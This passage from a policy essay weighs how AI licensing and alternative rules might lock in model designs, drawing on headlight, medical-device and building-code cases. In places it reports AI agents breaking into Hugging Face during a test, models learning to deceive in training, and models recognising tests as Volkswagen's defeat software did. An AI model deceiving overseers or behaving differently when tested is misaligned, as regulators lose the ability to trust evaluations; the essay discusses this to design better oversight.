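NHTSA also ran the final test on the low beams of three cars. Only the Ford Fusion's passed every scenario. The low beams of a Volvo and a Lexus met the existing American standard but cast too much light in some scenarios. Ordinary low beams do not have to pass the track test, so adaptive headlights had to stay within limits that some ordinary low beams exceed. This is the double standard Huber described, although NHTSA had a reason for it. An adaptive system that fails to detect an oncoming car could shine something like a high beam at that car's driver.

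#### Use and benefit since 2022

Adaptive headlights spread slowly under the rule. The rule differed from both the European requirements and SAE's recommended test, and carmakers had warned that these differences would force them to develop special equipment for the American market. Some asked NHTSA to reconsider, and the agency refused in December 2024 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Lamps, Reflective Devices, and Associated Equipment* (2024). American drivers were only just getting the technology in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *US drivers are finally getting the adaptive headlights*. A month later the agency announced a wider rewrite of its lighting standards, including the test procedures. Bomey's *U.S. moves to modernize headlight standards* (2026) explains that the change responds to growing complaints about glare from powerful LED lamps.

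Nobody knows how many crashes the delay caused. NHTSA said it could not quantify the rule's benefits because it could not accurately estimate how many crashes adaptive beams might affect or how well they would work. It cited a study that found 29 per cent of American road deaths in 2014 happened in the dark on unlit roads, but alcohol and tiredness contributed to many of those deaths.

Other measurements suggest the benefit is real. The American Automobile Association found in 2019 that European adaptive headlights lit the road as much as 86 per cent better than American low beams when another car was approaching. In 2021 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with headlights it rated good had 19 per cent fewer night-time single-vehicle crashes per mile than cars with headlights it rated poor. Those were mostly ordinary headlights, so the figure shows the value of seeing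 further rather than of adaptive beams in particular.

Of the three cases, headlights give critics of AI licensing their clearest example. A safety standard discouraged a design that carmakers, the public-interest groups that commented and the government's own crash investigators all wanted to allow. But no law required companies to get permission first, and the European system that did require permission admitted the design 16 years earlier. The standard held the design back because it described the familiar product and officials were slow to revise it. An AI law with no licensing requirement could also hold back new designs, for instance by requiring every model to have a system prompt.

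### The cases compared

| | Medical devices | Electric air taxis | Adaptive headlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule fixed | Comparison with an older device as the easier route | Categories of aircraft, with pilot and operating rules attached | Two beams with set amounts of light |
| Route for new designs | De Novo or premarket approval | Special conditions, then criteria written for each aircraft | Temporary exemption, or a petition to change the standard |
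| Delay | 7.2 months longer in review for the first high-risk device of a kind | 26 months between the first and revised certification basis; no type certificate after eight years | 16 years behind Europe; almost nine years from Toyota's petition |
| What ended it | Published guidance, mostly for later applicants | Nothing yet, though the FAA has written criteria and temporary operating rules | A new rule in 2022, though cars with the lights were slow to follow |

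The delays in the table measure different things, so the headlight delay can't be called 27 times as bad as the device delay. All three regulators had a route for designs that their rules did not cover, as the NRC did for unusual reactors, but officials used some routes much more reliably than others. The FDA reviews applications against targets measured in days, whereas Volkswagen waited more than five years for an answer to its request.

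These cases cannot show how often certification locks in a design. Headlights and air taxis attract attention because something went wrong, while a new feature approved under special conditions without trouble makes no news. Three designs held up for years by the rules would be 1.5 per cent of the total if 200 had sought approval in a decade, but half if only six had, and the accounts of those three delays would be the same in either case.

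Stern's study has less of this problem because it covers hundreds of devices that nobody complained about, so its 7.2 months is the best available estimate of an ordinary delay. But a full count would also include the designs that companies gave up on. When Stern wrote the 2014 version, the FDA did not publish how many devices had entered clinical trials without their makers ever applying for approval.

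## Proposals for rules that leave room for new designs

The American headlight standard held back a better lamp because it described the old one in detail. Some proposals for AI would avoid that problem by regulating the companies that build models, or the harm people do with models, while specifying as little as possible about the models themselves. Others would keep licensing but give developers of unfamiliar designs a quicker and clearer way to get a license.

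### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies that spend heavily on developing advanced AI. Its sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on this in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another figure or count only spending on compute. Dean Ball, the policy analyst who later complained that nobody knew the requirements for approval, wrote the paper with Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan. Ball has since joined OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), which such a law would almost certainly cover.

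Once a company spends enough, the law would cover all its risky activities, including how it guards research secrets, vets staff and uses models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the duties open. At a minimum, companies might have to disclose their tests and precautions. At most, inspectors might watch them as closely as they watch nuclear plants. Between these, a company might need a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for its riskiest decisions.

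They reject compute thresholds partly because nobody has settled what counts as training compute. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a model's final training run, 2 × 10²⁵ on generating artificial training text, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ on a run that failed halfway. The total, 1.15 × 10²⁶, is above the American state threshold, but the final run alone is below it. The total would be even harder to calculate for a model that keeps learning while people use it, and two states could reach different answers about the same model.

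In one of their puzzles, a company uses a model above the threshold to invent a more efficient architecture, then uses that architecture to train a second model that stays below the threshold. Should the law cover the second model because the first helped to design it? What if people did half the inventing, or the second model goes on to invent a third architecture? Lawmakers could answer these questions, but each answer would add detail to a rule that developers might soon outgrow.

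A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous property, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about how to measure such properties, and that a company could avoid being covered by not looking for them.

Their approach works well for a large company with a new design. The rules don't depend on whether a model resembles an older one, so the company needs no reference model. It might report regularly on any new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found, and report major decisions in between. Their examples of such decisions include new forms of training or algorithmic design. A company that switched to latent reasoning would therefore have to tell the government, but would not have to wait for permission unless lawmakers added a licence.

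This approach could miss a small company with a powerful new design. Renting the chips for a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would cost $135 million, as estimated earlier, so a start-up could rent enough for seven such runs in a year and spend only $945 million. If its architecture needed a tenth of the compute, one run would cost $13.5 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan count the exemption of small companies as an advantage because it protects experiments and competition. They concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for those models. A start-up that reached the frontier cheaply would be a worse gap, since its model could be as dangerous as any the law covers.

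They also discuss a compromise in which training one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or $100 million of compute, would bring the whole company under the law. That would still miss the $13.5 million model. Also requiring every company to report a dangerous ability would catch it, but only if the company looked for the ability, which raises the incentive problem again. A spending trigger thus gives small developers a great deal of certainty but sacrifices some safety, and the loss grows as new designs become more efficient.

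### Preparing first and regulating later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments hold back most restrictions for now but prepare to impose them. They think AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody can say what such systems will be like. They want governments to start preparing at once, because hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. Companies would report on their models, and outside auditors would later check the reports. The law would protect employees who warned officials of danger. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit on these preparations, even on measures with a 95 per cent chance of proving useless.

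Winter and Bullock's reason for waiting is close to the critics' argument about lock-in. They think regulation is harder to change and more dependent on early choices than people expect, and that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law about home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. California's failed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define which models the law covers, because it can revise a definition faster than a legislature can. They accept that this gives unelected officials more power.

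Under this plan, a start-up with an unusual architecture would not need permission, and any report it had to file would be short. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required roughly five companies to email the government every few months. But preparation can also favour the transformer if officials test only language models. A government that followed this plan would need to spend part of the money on designs that the leading companies do not sell.

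The plan risks letting a company release a dangerous model before the government is ready to stop it. Winter and Bullock mention Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Releasing a model like that without warning would probably have been legal. They suggest rules that take effect only after a specified event. For example, a law passed now might require developers to get permission once any model can break into a hospital network unaided. Someone would still have to test for that ability, and the test would have to work on every design.

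The plan's timetable has also become less realistic. Two months after the essay appeared, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit another. Winter and Bullock had warned that an unprepared government might regulate badly in a hurry, and they were right. But the government's actions also suggest that politicians will not wait for the preparation to finish.

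### Punishing harm whatever the tool

A simpler idea is to have no AI regulation at all. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the law should punish bad outcomes however they come about. Killing someone, for example, is already illegal, whether the killer uses a hammer, a car or an AI. The paper also argues that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term that legislators cannot define, and that Colorado's definition is so broad that it seems to cover even a light switch.

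No rule could be more neutral between architectures. A start-up whose model reasons in latent states instead of readable text would not have to file anything or wait for approval. But its legal position would be less certain than it might expect, because a court deciding whether it had been careless could consider what other developers normally do. If they all have staff who read their models' reasoning, the start-up would have to explain why it did not.

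Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some harms arise before anyone uses a model. During training, a model may learn to deceive people, and its users are unlikely to notice, especially if they are the ones it deceives. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had misused them.

The threat of damages is also a weak deterrent for small companies. Suppose a start-up has $20 million and its model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $200,000 a year. If it cares only about money, it will not pay $1 million a year for a precaution that removes the danger, even though the precaution would prevent five times that amount in expected harm.

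Laws that regulate uses of AI before harm occurs can put new designs at a disadvantage. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from organisations that used AI in decisions about areas such as jobs, loans and healthcare. Small firms might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The people filling in these forms would have had to answer technical questions that AI researchers struggle with. A bank would probably buy a model whose maker had already answered them for 50 other banks, which today would be a transformer.

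### Making a licence easier for unusual designs

A government that wants the protection of a licence can borrow from the regulators of reactors, medical devices and cars. An equivalence clause would let a developer replace any listed test or safeguard with another that protects at least as well against the same risk. Such a clause would leave developers more room than recital (f) of the EU's Code, which also calls for the alternative to be more efficient. The regulator would first have to state the purpose of each requirement so that developers know what an alternative must achieve.

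Proving equivalence is harder than it sounds. Suppose staff who read a transformer's reasoning catch 95 per cent of harmful plans, and the start-up with labelled concepts claims that its alarm does as well. If the regulator wants 95 per cent confidence, the alarm could pass by catching all of 59 staged plans. A method that catches 95 per cent would manage this only about one time in 20:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

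An alarm exactly as good as the accepted method would therefore nearly always fail. Even one that caught 99 per cent of plans would fail about 45 per cent of the time. More trials would improve the better alarm's chance of passing, but would not help an alarm that only matched the accepted method.

The clause therefore needs a margin. If the start-up had to show only that its alarm catches more than 90 per cent of plans, an alarm as good as the accepted method would pass a test of 200 staged plans about four times in five. But the regulator might also accept an alarm that misses almost twice as many plans as the accepted method. Lawmakers should decide openly how much of that risk to take. They should also set a deadline for answers, since Volkswagen waited more than five years for a decision on its headlights.

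An optional second route to a license would go further than replacing single tests. Part 53 gives reactor companies such a route, and an AI version might let developers choose between a fixed set of tests for language models and a safety case with no prescribed tests. A developer whose transformer fails the tests might then try the safety case, hoping its examiners have fewer similar cases to compare it with. Both routes would therefore need the same limits on risk, and applicants should have to disclose earlier refusals. Examiners on the second route would also get little practice if few developers chose it, so the government might pay an established company to take a familiar model through it first.

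Early meetings with reviewers could shorten the delay itself, which cost the new design in the earlier example $75 million in sales. If its developer had shown it to reviewers six months before training ended, the reviewers could have written the tests during training. Stern's study of medical devices suggests that much of a pioneer's delay comes from unclear instructions, so the meetings should end with a written list of what to submit. Publishing the list, without trade secrets, would help the second applicant and keep large companies from gaining too much through private meetings. A different team should judge the results, because officials who helped design a test may be slow to doubt it.

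Limited licences would let a developer gather evidence from real use before a full review. The FDA already allows companies to use unapproved devices in clinical trials. An AI regulator might allow 1,000 customers for 180 days, with the weights kept on the developer's servers. At 50 conversations a day each, the trial would produce 9 million conversations. If none went seriously wrong, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about one in 3 million. At 100 million conversations a day after full release, that could still mean 33 serious failures a day. Criminals are unlikely to join the trial, so it would reveal common faults but not rare ones or deliberate misuse. Even the common faults would show up only if the licence required good records. The licence for the Fort St. Vrain nuclear reactor did not produce them.

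Public money could cover the cost of being first. In the earlier example of three start-ups, a government that paid the $12 million for tests would make $30 million of sales possible. Winter and Bullock already want subsidies for independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Some of the money would go to designs that never reach the market, so the government could pay in stages, beginning once a small model works. Britain's AI Security Institute has spent public money on tests for years, mostly of language models, which would weaken any complaint from established companies that taxpayers are helping their rivals.

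Fixed review dates would stop regulators from keeping old tests out of habit. Each test could lapse after two years unless the regulator showed that the test still predicted harm and worked on the designs developers were submitting. If a test lapsed with no replacement, developers would still have a duty to be safe and would have to offer other evidence. To protect companies partway through a long project, the regulator could honour a test plan it had already agreed for a particular model, unless it discovered a new danger. That exception would give companies less certainty, but without it the regulator might have to approve a model it knew to be unsafe.

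### Private verifiers

All this needs expert staff, whom governments struggle to hire. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the results they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to hire one. The private regulators would compete for customers and invent their own methods. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), also says they might build technology that directly controls what a company does. Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be a customer of these regulators.

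Competition between private regulators could help new designs, because one might specialise in latent reasoners while others dealt with transformers. But if tests for a new architecture cost $12 million and each customer brings in $1 million after other expenses, the specialist needs 12 customers to break even, so the first developer of that architecture would probably find no regulator to hire.

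Companies may also choose the most lenient regulator, and the government could find that leniency hard to detect. Suppose one private regulator approves models that each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster. With ten such models on the market for three years, there is a 74 per cent chance (0.99³⁰) that no disaster happens and the regulator's record looks perfect. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that insurers stand to lose their own money if they misjudge the risk. Insurance would also help with the start-up that could pay only $20 million of a $500 million loss. But insurers have no claims history for a new architecture, so they would probably charge more to cover it or refuse.

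American states have begun to try parts of the idea. Illinois requires yearly independent audits of the major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) reports that Connecticut has created a pilot programme for private verifiers. California's law requires a state agency to publish criteria for approving verifiers by January 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, which leaves room for specialists in unusual designs. No developer has to hire a verifier, and an audit counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. An early version would have protected developers who complied from such lawsuits, The Dispatch reported.

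California law requires the state's working groups on AI standards to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It does not say which companies, so a start-up with a new architecture could join, but OpenAI or Google can more easily spare an engineer for a year of meetings. OpenAI supported the law, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed it because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

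#### Who would write the tests for an industry regulator

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a national body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the plan would have given the AI and finance industries a larger role in setting safety standards together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published a similar plan that week, with a board of independent experts to review models. Industry would fund the body, which would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised it.

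The body does not exist. A draft executive order to create it circulated inside the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). The six companies that made voluntary commitments in December will hire their own auditors and adopt internal standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). For now, established companies choose much of what their auditors will check.

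They would probably have strongly influenced the FINRA-style body's tests too, since they would have paid for it and employ most of the experienced testers. *Beyond Training* finds that companies cannot form the independent authority that trustworthy verification needs if they alone set the standards. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, draws on the history of finance to argue that self-regulation can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

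Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants an independent board to set AI standards, and wants auditors to check companies against them. His model is the board that sets international accounting standards. It began in 1973 as an industry committee and became independent in 2001 under pressure from American regulators. Its members gave up their links to firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. From 2009, a group of public regulators could veto appointments, but not the standards themselves.

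Such a board would be much less likely to protect particular companies. It could still favour the transformer, because experts who cut ties with their employers would keep what they learned there. Gadinis also says that the EU's AI Act copied procedures that the companies had already built. Rules about who reviews a model and who can stop its release would suit any architecture, but a board that also copied the companies' tests would adopt their assumptions about design. Reserving some seats for people who work on other architectures would be an easy precaution.

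### When rules about results fail

Private verifiers and equivalence clauses both depend on someone checking results properly. Such checking failed badly in New Zealand after the country replaced detailed local building rules with a national performance-based code in the early 1990s. The code required walls to keep out water that could damage the building, but let builders choose the method. Private certifiers competed with local councils to approve the work.

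Builders put up thousands of houses with smooth plaster-like walls, little or no roof overhang and no gap behind the cladding to let water drain. From the mid-1990s many also used untreated timber frames. Rain got in through small cracks and the frames rotted, often for years before the owners noticed. In 2009 the accountants PwC estimated that about 42,000 homes had been affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion. Insurers stopped covering the private certifiers for leaks, the certifiers went out of business, and many owners sued the councils.

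New Zealand's performance-based building code required the right result, but an inspector could not see on the day of approval whether a wall would still be dry in ten years, and nobody had enough experience with the new combination of materials to predict it. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the case, put much of the blame on weak accountability. New Zealand kept the code but tightened the checks and gave builders more detailed guidance on how to keep water out. An AI regulator would face a similar problem with a hidden goal that became apparent only long after release.

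American rules limited the nitrogen oxides in a car's exhaust, and officials measured them in a laboratory while the car ran on rollers. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide that could detect such a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software fully switched on the emission controls only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment.

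A prescriptive rule might not have stopped this, because the cars had emission controls, which the software turned down. The case shows the risk of using any test that the product can recognise. An AI model may recognise a test without any engineer intending it, and a standard test that every developer knows in advance makes this easier. Examiners should run some unannounced tests and compare the results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

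In 2003 Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued that the best type of rule depends on how similar the regulated companies are and how well the government can measure results. If the companies are much alike, the government can prescribe a technology. If it can measure results well, it should set a performance standard and let companies choose how to meet it. If the companies differ and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer suggest management-based rules, which require each company to study its own risks, plan how to control them and keep records that inspectors can check. Food safety laws work this way when they require a factory to identify the points at which its products could become contaminated.

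Coglianese and Colton Crum recommended this approach for AI in 2025 because AI systems and their uses vary widely. It suits new architectures because a developer can plan for the weaknesses of its own design. But a company can write an impressive plan and ignore it, and large companies have more staff to write plans.

A licensing regulator could match the kind of rule to the harm. Examiners can measure hacking ability fairly well on almost any model that can use a computer, so a limit on test results makes sense for that harm. Nobody can yet measure the risk of losing control of a model in the same way. For that risk, the start-up with labelled concepts could submit a plan explaining how its staff will use the labels and what they will do if one proves false. Inspectors would then make unannounced checks on the model in use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars.
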